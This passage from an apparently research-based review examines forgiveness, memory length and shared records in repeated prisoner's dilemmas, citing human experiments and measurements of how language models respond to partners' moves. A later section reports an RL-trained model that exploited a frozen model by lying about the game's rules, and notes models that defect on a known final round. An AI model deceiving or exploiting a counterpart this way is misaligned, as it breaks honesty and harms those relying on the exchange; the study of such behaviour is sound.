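| Contrite tit-for-tat | CD, DC, CC | 2 | 2.98 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | Retaliation in turn, three weeks on average | 3 | 2.97 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CD, DD, CC | 5 | 2.95 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | Retaliation in turn until the next accident | No fixed limit | 2.25 | 2.5 | 1 |

The four remedies differ by only 0.04 points when errors are accidental, but by far more when a partner cheats. Tit-for-two-tats recovers best from errors but is the easiest to exploit, averaging 1.5 points against a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting.

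An agent can stay lenient over two weeks if it randomises. With these payoffs, it could cooperate with probability 2/3 while one defection remains in its two-week record and with probability 4/9 after two in a row. The theorem of Glynatsi and colleagues implies that checking B's deterministic replies based on B's own last two moves is enough. B's best ways to cheat are once every three weeks and twice in a row every four weeks, and both only break even.

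The best remedy also depends on how the partner handles mistakes. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift using tournaments, simulated populations and theory. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit-for-tat was even better when they had. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

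A match between agent A and an ordinary tit-for-tat partner, B, helps explain the first two results. If A is contrite and errs, it accepts B's punishment and cooperation resumes. But if B errs, A punishes it, B copies the punishment, and A treats this as a new offence, which starts a spiral of retaliation. Contrition therefore repairs only A's own mistakes. A generous agent can end the spiral whoever started it. Win-stay, lose-shift has a different weakness, averaging only half a point per round against an unconditional defector.

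All these sequences assume that both agents move simultaneously. Many trading agents take turns instead, and *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) shows that this can reverse the results. When moves alternate, an accident between two win-stay, lose-shift players starts a six-turn cycle that never returns to steady cooperation, and an accident between two tit-for-tat players leads to unbroken mutual defection. A rule called Firm But Fair, which defects only after it has cooperated and its partner has defected, recovers immediately when players take turns but not when they move simultaneously. Boerlijst and colleagues report that contrite tit-for-tat is stable in both versions.

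### How people respond to noise

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested what people do when they know that accidents happen. They recruited 384 subjects at Harvard to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, so games averaged about eight rounds, after which subjects moved to a new partner. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Subjects learned when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the one the partner had chosen.

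A subject who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times that amount. For the multiplier of 4, the researchers also ran sessions with an error rate of 1/16 and sessions with no errors. The table covers the last four games of each session. Leniency is how often subjects kept cooperating when a partner defected for the first time after unbroken cooperation. Some subjects started out cooperating, then defected after their partner did. Forgiveness is how often these subjects cooperated again in the next round.

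| Benefit-to-cost ratio | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Cooperation | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% | 82% | 78% |
| Leniency | 17% or 29% | 63% | 67% | 66% | 77% | 42% |
| Forgiveness | 15% | 18% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 19% |

The paper gives two figures for leniency at the lowest ratio, both far below those at the higher ratios. Always defecting is the only equilibrium at that ratio, so subjects had little to gain from leniency.

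People were more patient when a defection might have been an accident, and many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. They also considered more past rounds when deciding what to do. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which of 20 strategies best explained play in each treatment. Strategies with at most one round of memory accounted for 33 per cent of play with errors and 76 per cent without, though the second figure includes data from earlier experiments. At a ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, tit-for-two-tats had an estimated share of 20 per cent and plain tit-for-tat 7 per cent. The researchers found no evidence that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift in the main treatments, although it would have been an equilibrium for both players to use it at that ratio.

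The lenient strategy tit-for-two-tats also scored well against the mix of strategies at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4. Its expected payoff was 29.7 points a game, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for always defecting. Yet 23 per cent of subjects appeared to always defect. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that people who almost never try cooperating don't discover what it would earn them.

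The success of tit-for-two-tats depended on partners not exploiting its weakness. Alternating between defection and cooperation does better against it in every treatment, but hardly any subjects did this. Defecting once at the start and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used. An agent can't assume that a program searching for profitable deviations will not use these strategies. FORRT's page on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one replication of the main experiment, published in 2016, and records it as successful.

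### When people see a longer record

Fudenberg and colleagues let subjects decide how far back to look, whereas *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, by Ma and colleagues (2021), controlled how much history its subjects could see. The researchers put 368 students at Beijing Normal University into groups of eight and paired them anonymously and at random within their group each round, so subjects could track a partner only through what the screen showed. Depending on the session, it showed what the two had done in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 meetings. Payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the computer never changed a move.

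Over the last 70 rounds analysed, cooperation peaked at about 60 per cent among subjects who saw a record of two meetings. That was significantly higher than with no record or with four meetings, but not significantly higher than with one or three. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some memory helps and that four meetings can be worse than two, but weak evidence that two is the best number.

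Ma and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects. Subjects who saw only cooperation in the record sometimes defected anyway, but did so less often when the record was longer. In their fitted model, this rate is 30 per cent with one meeting, 9 per cent with two and below 1 per cent with four. But past defections reduced cooperation by more than past cooperation increased it, so a longer record that contained both lowered cooperation overall. Subjects who saw only mutual defection were also less likely to try cooperating again when the record covered two or more meetings. The model matches the cooperation rates well, but the researchers chose its two parameters to fit those same rates.

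Longer memory thus accompanied patience at Harvard but lower cooperation in Beijing when it extended beyond two meetings. The most likely reason is that defections could be accidental only at Harvard. Subjects there knew that one move in eight was an accident, so a second round of evidence could clear a partner who had defected. In Beijing, where every defection was deliberate, a longer record gave subjects more reasons for distrust. In the Harvard sessions without errors, leniency fell to 42 per cent and the partner's move two rounds earlier had no significant effect, which fits this explanation.

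The payoffs may also have mattered, since the Beijing game corresponds to a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, at which the Harvard subjects seldom forgave. The experiments also differed in how often partners met. Each Beijing subject had seven relationships under way at once and met the same partner only about once in seven rounds. Neither experiment varied both the error rate and the length of the record, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Language models can show a similar drop in cooperation when given long histories.

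### Forgetting is not forgiving

An agent forgets a defection when it deletes its record of it, and forgives the defection when it cooperates despite the record. It can do either without the other. Tit-for-tat forgets everything older than a week but still keeps a retaliation spiral going forever, because each week's retaliation is a new defection for the other side to punish. Tit-for-two-tats forgives a first defection but has to remember it to recognise a second.

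Deleting the record of a defection as soon as the agent forgives it removes the evidence the agent needs to tolerate errors safely. In the 80-week test, A overlooks up to three defections and acts on the fourth. If A erased each defection after overlooking it, the count would never exceed one, and A could not tell a partner that cheated in 10 per cent of weeks from one that defected once by accident.

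The rule that led to lasting mutual defection can also be repaired without shortening its memory. Suppose both agents still punish any defection for n weeks but, like contrite agents, don't record justified punishments as offences. After B's accident, A defects for n weeks while B cooperates, and then the record of the accident expires, leaving nothing to punish. The pair loses n + 1 points, or 3 with a two-week memory. B bears the whole loss, since A collects 5 points in each week of punishment, and the loss is still large when n is large. If the two agents disagree about whether the first defection happened, each will again record the other's punishment as an offence.

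## Many partners: mixed-up records and reputation

Crosstalk can lead an agent with several partners to punish one of them for what another did. This can happen even when no one ships or logs the wrong grade, if the agent consults the wrong record.

*Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) models players who mix up their records of different partners. Each player keeps a separate record of every partner's last move. Whenever two players meet, each has a probability γ, the crosstalk rate, of acting on its record of its previous partner instead of its current one.

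### How one cheat spoils other relationships

Suppose A, B and X all trade with one another. A and B play tit-for-tat, and X always defects.

1. X cheats A.
2. A deals with B next but consults its record of X, so A defects while B cooperates.
3. At their next meeting B punishes A, while A cooperates because B did so last time.

A and B now keep retaliating against each other. Further mix-ups can't end this, because X's record always shows a defection, so mistaking it for a partner's record can only replace a cooperative move with a defection. Once A and B have both defected in the same round, nothing restores cooperation. Reiter and colleagues found that a single unconditional defector eventually turns a group of tit-for-tat players into defectors, regardless of the network's shape or how rare the crosstalk is.

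Forgiveness stops the collapse. The next table shows the results of the paper's equations for A, B and X when the crosstalk rate is 0.1 and A and B forgive each defection with probability q.

| Chance of forgiving, q | 0 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often A and B cooperate with each other | 0% | 69% | 91% | 95% |
| How often they cooperate with X | 0% | 13% | 36% | 52% |
| X's average points | 1 | 1.52 | 2.45 | 3.10 |

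If A and B kept their records apart, forgiving one defection in ten would be enough for full cooperation between them. With crosstalk, they need to forgive about a third to get cooperation above 90 per cent. But X gains from the extra forgiveness, and also when A or B mistakes it for an honest partner. If they forgive half of all defections, X earns more than the 3 points it would get from steady cooperation.

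The second effect matters more in larger groups. Reiter and colleagues placed one defector among 15 players who forgave a third of defections. Cooperating raised the partner's payoff by 3 and lowered the cooperator's own by 1. When everyone dealt with everyone else, the cooperative players earned more than the defector up to a crosstalk rate of 0.41. At that rate, by the same equations, they still cooperated with each other about 95 per cent of the time, but they also cooperated with the defector 58 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent without crosstalk. When the players formed a circle, each with only two partners, the threshold was 0.85, because a player's last partner was often also the current one.

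The safe range of forgiveness therefore narrows from both ends. In the fully connected group without crosstalk, players can forgive up to 61 per cent of defections before the defector earns more than they do. That limit falls to 51 per cent at a crosstalk rate of 0.2 and 35 per cent at 0.4. The level of forgiveness that gives players the largest lead over the defector rises from zero to about 8 per cent at a rate of 0.3, then falls again. At lower rates, a little more forgiveness keeps defection from spreading. When mix-ups are frequent, defection spreads anyway, and players do better by forgiving less to limit what the defector earns.

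Crosstalk's one benefit is that forgiving players return to full cooperation faster after a single accident in a group with no defectors, because each mix-up gives them another chance to replace a bad record with a good one. But in simulated evolution, crosstalk made cooperation less common and let extortion persist in large populations, where extortion normally fails.

### What people do when they have too much to remember

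In Milinski and Wedekind (1998), *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, students played the repeated prisoner's dilemma either continuously or with a turn at the card-matching game Memory after every round. Most who played without interruption used strategies similar to win-stay, lose-shift, and the rest used generous tit-for-tat. The interruptions increased the share using generous tit-for-tat, which doesn't require players to remember their own last move. Students who kept to the more complex strategies did better in the prisoner's dilemma but worse at Memory.

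In *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015), Soutschek and Schubert found that having to keep updating other information impaired people's use of strategies, but just holding it in mind did not. Dealing with many partners requires constant updating, since every meeting replaces an entry in memory.

In *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (2011), Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues measured how well people could remember their partners' moves. They showed 216 participants a series of simulated partners, each with a name, a photograph and a randomly chosen move, and paid them for recalling what each partner had done last time.

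| Number of partners | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 9.5% | 22.5% | 24.0% |

Guesses would be wrong 50 per cent of the time, so people with ten or more partners were in effect guessing about half the time. Meeting one other partner in between roughly doubled the error rate, but having more rounds with each partner made no difference. Many participants coped by memorising only the cooperators or only the defectors and inferring the rest.

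Stevens and colleagues then built this pattern of forgetting into simulated players that used nine standard strategies, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Always defecting took over in 83 per cent of runs and grim trigger in the other 17 per cent, and players cooperated in only 6.2 per cent of interactions. Even with the milder forgetting seen with five partners, they cooperated in only 12.8 per cent. People cooperate far more than this in most experiments, so they probably don't track each partner's last move. Stevens and colleagues suggest that people sort partners into types or form a general impression of each one.

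Mixed-up memories may not be the main reason why people cooperate less when they play more games at once. In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025) had 316 students play either one repeated game or two at once. Students cooperated 78.6 per cent of the time in the high-benefit game when it was their only game, and 62.4 per cent when they also played a second game with someone else. This gap was already there in the first round, when there were no earlier moves to mix up. Students also responded almost entirely to the right partner. After cooperation in the high-benefit game, they cooperated again 85.8 per cent of the time if their other partner had also cooperated and 84.2 per cent if not. But two partners are few enough to remember, so this experiment can't show what happens with fifteen.

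### Keeping partners apart in software

An agent that looks up each partner in a database by a unique identifier avoids the problem that Stevens and colleagues measured. Its record of the fifteenth partner is as accurate as its record of the first, and dealings with other partners don't alter it. Stevens and colleagues contrast this kind of lookup with human memory, which they compare to a search engine, where one cue can bring up many competing items.

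Some agents also find old notes by searching for similar text, so a search about one supplier's late delivery may retrieve a note about another's. An operator who puts several negotiations into one prompt creates the same risk, because the language model then reads every partner's moves together. Storing each partner's records separately doesn't help if the program combines them before the model decides.

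A shared summary, such as "suppliers have been unreliable lately", builds crosstalk into the record. Reiter and colleagues studied a version of this in which players add the current partner's last move, weighted by 1 − γ, to the average of all partners' last moves, weighted by γ. Suppose γ is 0.7, cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, and an agent with four suppliers treats any that scores above 0.5 as a cooperator. If one supplier is a cheat, it scores 0.7 × 3/4 = 0.525, and the agent treats it as honest. If three are cheats, the honest one scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/4 = 0.475, and the agent treats it as a cheat.

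The simplest protection is to keep a separate record for each partner and load only that record when dealing with them. An operator can test whether records are getting mixed up by changing one partner's record and checking whether the agent treats another partner differently. Pooled information is still useful for deciding how to treat a partner with no record yet.

### Records that others can read

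In large groups, any two members may also seldom meet, a problem that good record-keeping can't solve. *The role of memory in transition from direct to indirect reciprocity* (2018) models agents whose memory capacity uses up resources. In larger groups, the best memory capacity for dealing with exploiters is higher, and cooperators take longer to catch up with defectors. Above a certain group size, direct reciprocity can no longer sustain cooperation.

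Agents can share their records of past partners. In indirect reciprocity, an agent bases its treatment of a partner on how that partner has treated others. If X cheats A, B may refuse to trade with X, even if X never meets A again. Sharing also spreads errors, since one false entry can turn every agent that reads it against an honest partner.

A shared record may contain only what an agent did (first-order information), or also whom it did this to and how that partner had behaved before (higher-order information). The difference matters as soon as anyone punishes a cheat. Suppose a fourth agent, Y, joins A, B and X and can read only first-order information.

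| Week | What happens | First-order record | With higher-order information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X cheats A | X defected | X defected against an honest partner |
| 2 | B defects to punish X | B defected | B defected against a cheat |
| 3 | Y defects because of B's record | Y defected | Y defected against an honest partner |

In the first-order record, B looks exactly like X. Y therefore punishes B as a cheat, although B was punishing a cheat. Y's own record now shows a defection, which gives the next agent a reason to defect against Y.

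This gives B a reason not to punish X. If B expects X to defect, B earns 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. But if B's next partner sees the defection and both then defect, B earns 1 point that week instead of 3. So B does better by cooperating with X if the chance of another dealing is above 1/2. If every agent reasons this way, none of them will punish X.

Higher-order information lets agents apply the rule of standing that contrite tit-for-tat uses, under which an agent keeps its good standing when it defects against a partner in bad standing. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *CoopEval* that a strict version of this rule, in which an agent that loses its good standing never regains it, can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents if further interactions are likely enough. The proof needs the whole history, because judging B's defection against X requires X's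 record, and judging X requires the records of X's earlier partners. With first-order information alone, they prove only a weaker result, in which cooperation may depend on threats that agents would not want to carry out.

Higher-order information can also expose an agent that always cooperates, even with cheats, and so leaves the burden of punishing them to others. But it requires every reader to judge correctly who was at fault in a dispute between two other agents. Shared records of either kind fail if a cheat can return under a new name, and the law may require record keepers to delete old entries.

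### Language models with changing partners

Tewolde and colleagues compared these arrangements using six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models had instructions to maximise their own points. They played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0; a traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other's price; a trust game, in which an investor's partner may keep the returns; and a public-goods game with three players.

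The researchers tested four ways of supporting cooperation:

- Repetition: the same players meet again, with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: the probability and the length of the record are the same, but partners change every round. Players see either first-order or higher-order information about the new partner.
- Mediation: players may let a third party move for them. It can cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.
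- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on their moves. In this prisoner's dilemma, if a player who defects on a cooperator has to pay it 2 points, defecting on a cooperator earns only 1 point and cooperating becomes the better move whatever the other player does.

For mediation and contracts, the models wrote and voted on the proposals themselves. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which higher-earning models gradually replaced the others.

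| Arrangement | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | All four games, after higher earners spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 99% |
| Reputation, first-order | 32% | 41% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, higher-order | 23% | 36% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 100% |

Changing partners cut the gain from 59 per cent to 32 per cent or less, even though the models could read their new partner's record. With changing partners, the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had just defected, and they raised doubts about the other players' intentions in 58 per cent of their explanations.

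In theory, higher-order information should have helped, but results with it were slightly worse. Most of the gap comes from the trust game, where the models achieved 67 per cent of the possible gain with first-order information and 43 per cent with higher-order information. The difference was small in the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers ran each combination only three times. They also let each model decide what counted as bad behaviour. A system that assigns every agent a standing by a fixed rule might do better, because the models would not have to work out from raw histories who deserved punishment.

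People also cooperate less when partners change. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with human results from an earlier 100-round experiment. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. None of the models showed a drop close to that size. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions. When partners changed, Gemma's cooperation fell from 93 to 88 per cent and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

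The study is weak evidence about language models in general. Gao and Raffo ran one trial per model in each condition, and the opponent in the changing-partner condition had no memory, so it could not reward cooperation or punish defection. They also told the models to act as human decision-makers with a limited ability to compute strategies. Still, a model that cooperates in every round no matter who it faces would be easy to cheat in a market with many strangers.

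### How far back a shared record should go

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the record in the prisoner's dilemma. With higher-order information, the models averaged 1.54 points when they saw two rounds, 1.36 with three and 1.41 with four. With first-order information, the averages were 1.49, 1.41 and 1.42. Scores were highest with the shortest record in both cases, but they did not fall further between three rounds and four. When partners stayed the same, the length made no consistent difference.

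Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel (2012), in *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, found a similar advantage for limited memory in a simulated network. Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and learn how others have behaved from their own interactions and their neighbours' interactions. Each agent can use information from only its last h interactions. When h was very small, cooperation did not emerge in the long run. A memory of around 5 to 10 periods could produce largely cooperative societies, but longer memories reduced cooperation.

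That range doesn't translate directly into a retention rule for a trading agent, because h limits an agent's total memory. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* applied its limit to each partner separately, and a limit of two meetings produced the most cooperation. An agent that keeps the last ten deliveries from each of forty suppliers has up to 400 entries. If it keeps only the last ten deliveries overall, it has no record of at least thirty suppliers, and a supplier that cheated can clear its record by waiting while the agent deals with others.

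## How language models treat a partner's last moves

An operator can measure how likely an agent built on a language model is to cooperate after CC, CD, DC and DD by showing the model each outcome many times and counting how often it cooperates. The model has no written list of these probabilities, but the counts give estimates of them, which together define a memory-one strategy. The operator can then analyze that strategy with the same calculations used for tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

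### Five models with a record of one round

Pal and colleagues measured five models in this way. Their prompt called the two options L and R and avoided the usual vocabulary of the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and they asked for each decision 50 times. The table shows how many times each model cooperated after each pair of moves, with the model's own move listed first. The last column gives the average payoff for two copies of the model with 1 per cent noise, calculated from these counts using the Markov-chain method.

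| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Two copies, 1% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | 2.78 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | 2.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | 2.96 |

GPT-4o played grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 played Firm But Fair, defecting only after a round in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected. GPT-5's play fell between Firm But Fair and win-stay, lose-shift. Gemini played a noisy version of win-stay, lose-shift, and Llama came closest to generous tit-for-tat.

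Claude Sonnet 4's strategy won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues calculated between the measured strategies. But those tournaments had no accidents, and in the first, every pair without Gemini averaged 3 points. After an accident, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 take turns retaliating, as tit-for-tat agents do. The next accident always ends the retaliation, so they spend about half their time cooperating, compared with a quarter for tit-for-tat agents.

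In a game that never ends, all five models' strategies are partner strategies. With a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's are. Claude Sonnet 4's strategy fails because a partner gains by always cheating it, as with win-stay, lose-shift. The failure is small, since only 2 per cent of a million random memory-one opponents earned more against the strategy than a copy of itself does. Llama's success is uncertain. It forgave 13 of 50 defections, so its true forgiveness rate is somewhere between 16 and 40 per cent, and a partner gains by cheating it every other round once that rate reaches about a third.

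These results came from a prompt that mentioned only "several rounds". When the prompt gave a chance that the game would stop, Llama switched to grim trigger, whether the chance was 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't change its play, although at 50 per cent every random opponent did better against it than its copy did. GPT-5 adjusted more sensibly. It cooperated after its own defection 43 times in 50 when the chance was 1 per cent, and 9 times in 50 when it was 50 per cent.

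### Adding a second round

Pal and colleagues then showed the models the last two rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 now defected in all 50 trials when its partner had exploited it in the first round and both had cooperated in the second. GPT-5 behaved more like a contrite agent. It cooperated in 46 of 50 trials when it had defected on its partner and the partner had then defected on it, but it never cooperated when the partner had defected unprovoked after mutual cooperation.

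Llama moved towards tit-for-two-tats. It cooperated after a single defection 38 times in 50, but never after two in a row. At these rates, a partner that defected every other week would average about 3.7 points.

The next table shows how long two copies of each model would take to cooperate again after one accidental defection, calculated from the measured rates.

| Model | Record of one round | Record of two rounds |
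|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| GPT-5 | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 weeks | Not until another accident |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not until another accident | Not until another accident |
| GPT-4o | Not until another accident | Not until another accident |

When Gemini remembered one round, it sometimes cooperated after mutual defection, which lets two copies return to cooperation. When it remembered two, it did so only if mutual cooperation had come just before the mutual defection, and that sequence never follows a one-sided accident. Claude Sonnet 4 also does worse with two rounds, because it no longer cooperates straight after its own accidental defection. Its copies therefore repeat DD, DC, DD, CD and average 1.75 points instead of 2.5.

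Zero cooperation in 50 trials is compatible with a true cooperation rate of up to 7 per cent, so some of these pairs might eventually recover. Still, adding a second round to the record changed how the models responded to the same last round, and in different directions. An operator who lengthens the record therefore has to measure the agent's strategy again.

### What one added sentence does

The prompt's instructions had an even larger effect. Pal and colleagues repeated the one-round experiment with one sentence added to the prompt and compared the results with standard strategies.

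| Added instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Firm But Fair | Near win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Near Firm But Fair | Near generous tit-for-tat |
| Get more points than the other agent | Always defects | Always defects | Always defects | Almost always defects | Near grim trigger |
| Maximise your own points | Always defects | Mostly defects | Mostly defects | Near win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
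| Think about fair outcomes | Firm But Fair | Almost always cooperates | Near Firm But Fair | Near Firm But Fair | Near Firm But Fair |
| Earn many points but do not exploit | Always cooperates | Near Firm But Fair | Always cooperates | Forgives 60% of defections | Near Firm But Fair |

The instruction to maximise one's own points matters most in practice, because a firm might easily give it to a purchasing agent, but it led to lower scores. In the tournament between strategies measured without an added sentence, Claude Sonnet 4's strategy averaged 3.00 points a round. When all five models were told to maximise their own points, Claude's strategy averaged 1.36 and the best, Llama's, averaged 1.79.

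Telling a model not to exploit others can instead leave it open to exploitation. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o cooperated in every trial, even when the partner had just defected, so a partner that kept defecting could take 5 points from them every week. The instruction about fairness was safer for these two models, which still punished most or all defections, but under it Gemini cooperated after 48 of 50 defections.

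### Grudges and changes between models

GPT-4 played grim trigger before GPT-4o did. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected in every remaining round. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the cover story made little difference.

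With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, GPT-4 earned 90 points by holding a grudge and would have earned only 72 by forgiving, because the program never retaliated. The prompt also gave the number of rounds, which removes the usual reason to cooperate. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 held a grudge, but not that doing so was a mistake. GPT-4 did resume cooperation when the prompt said that the other player sometimes made mistakes. The Harvard subjects were similarly more lenient when they knew that moves could be accidental.

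Some older models had the opposite fault. According to the review by Pal and colleagues, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 failed to retaliate even against partners that defected more than 70 per cent of the time.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The models differed little in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how some of them responded to a partner's last move in the cooperation games, most of which lasted ten rounds.

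| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Small differences in the last column can greatly change how long two copies of a model keep retaliating against each other. Suppose they take turns retaliating, and each week the injured copy forgives at the rate shown. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 would need about 22 weeks to stop, while two copies of Gemini 3 Flash would need more than six years. These estimates are rough because the rates pool several games and don't separate the cases in which the model had itself just defected. The nine most capable models also played each combination of game and opponent only once.

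The prompts gave the number of rounds, and models used this information differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. In the smaller experiment by Pal and colleagues, where the models played exactly ten rounds against each other, only GPT-5 defected at the end. Depending on the model, a purchasing agent that knows when a contract expires might therefore cut corners on the last delivery.

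Updating the model can also change how an agent treats the same record. The cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent with GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash.

Both experiments tested Llama 3.3 70B, with contradictory results. Pal and colleagues saw it cooperate every time after mutual cooperation, while Affonso found that it cooperated more often after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated. Affonso's prompts included the full history and a known end, and Affonso ran the model at a setting that makes its answers more variable. Affonso also shuffled the letters and order of the options, whereas Pal and colleagues always listed cooperation first and called it L. Neither experiment shows which difference was responsible. Until someone tests these differences separately, a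 strategy measured with one prompt is weak evidence of how the model will behave with another.

### Partners that practise on a fixed model

A partner with access to the same model can measure the model's behaviour itself, or train an agent against it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that could not change. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher reward.

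The language models played a ten-round negotiation game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, both players receive a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other player values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. Both do best over time if they are honest and the coins always go to whoever values them more.

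After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. One of its tricks was to misstate the rules. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. A longer record would not obviously have helped, since the rules of rock, paper, scissors were enough to expose the lie. Training an agent against a fixed GPT-5 nano gave a similar result in a single run, which took only about 56 hours on one graphics processor and $300 in GPT-5 nano charges. Both exploited models ran with low reasoning effort.

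Ordinary reinforcement learning also led models to defect when they trained against copies of themselves, in all three games that Piche and colleagues tried. Their alternative was Advantage Alignment, which changes what the training rewards. Let aₜ be how much better the agent does from round t onwards than in comparable games, and let bₜ be the same quantity for its partner. Ordinary training strengthens the agent's action in round t in proportion to aₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

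aₜ + βγbₜ × (the sum of γᵗ⁻ᵏaₖ over all earlier rounds k),

where β sets the strength of the extra term and γ, a number below 1, makes older rounds count for less.

The sum tracks how the game has gone for the agent, with older rounds counting less. Training favours actions that help the partner if the game has gone well and actions that hurt the partner if it has gone badly. In the prisoner's dilemma γ was 0.9, so a round ten weeks old counted about a third as much as the current one. The agent needs this calculation only during training.

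The result resembled tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents averaged 2.96 points against copies of themselves, compared with 1 without the extra term. The next table gives average rewards in Trust-and-Split, where the cooperators and defectors are also trained agents.

| Agent | Against its own kind | Against defectors | What the defectors earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
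| Defector | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A new agent learned to cooperate when the researchers trained it against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. However, the method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in defection, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, failed. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two negotiation games.

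### Forgiving at random

Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random, because a partner that could predict which ones the agent would forgive could defect only then. An agent that uses this strategy must therefore be able to forgive unpredictably and at the right rate.

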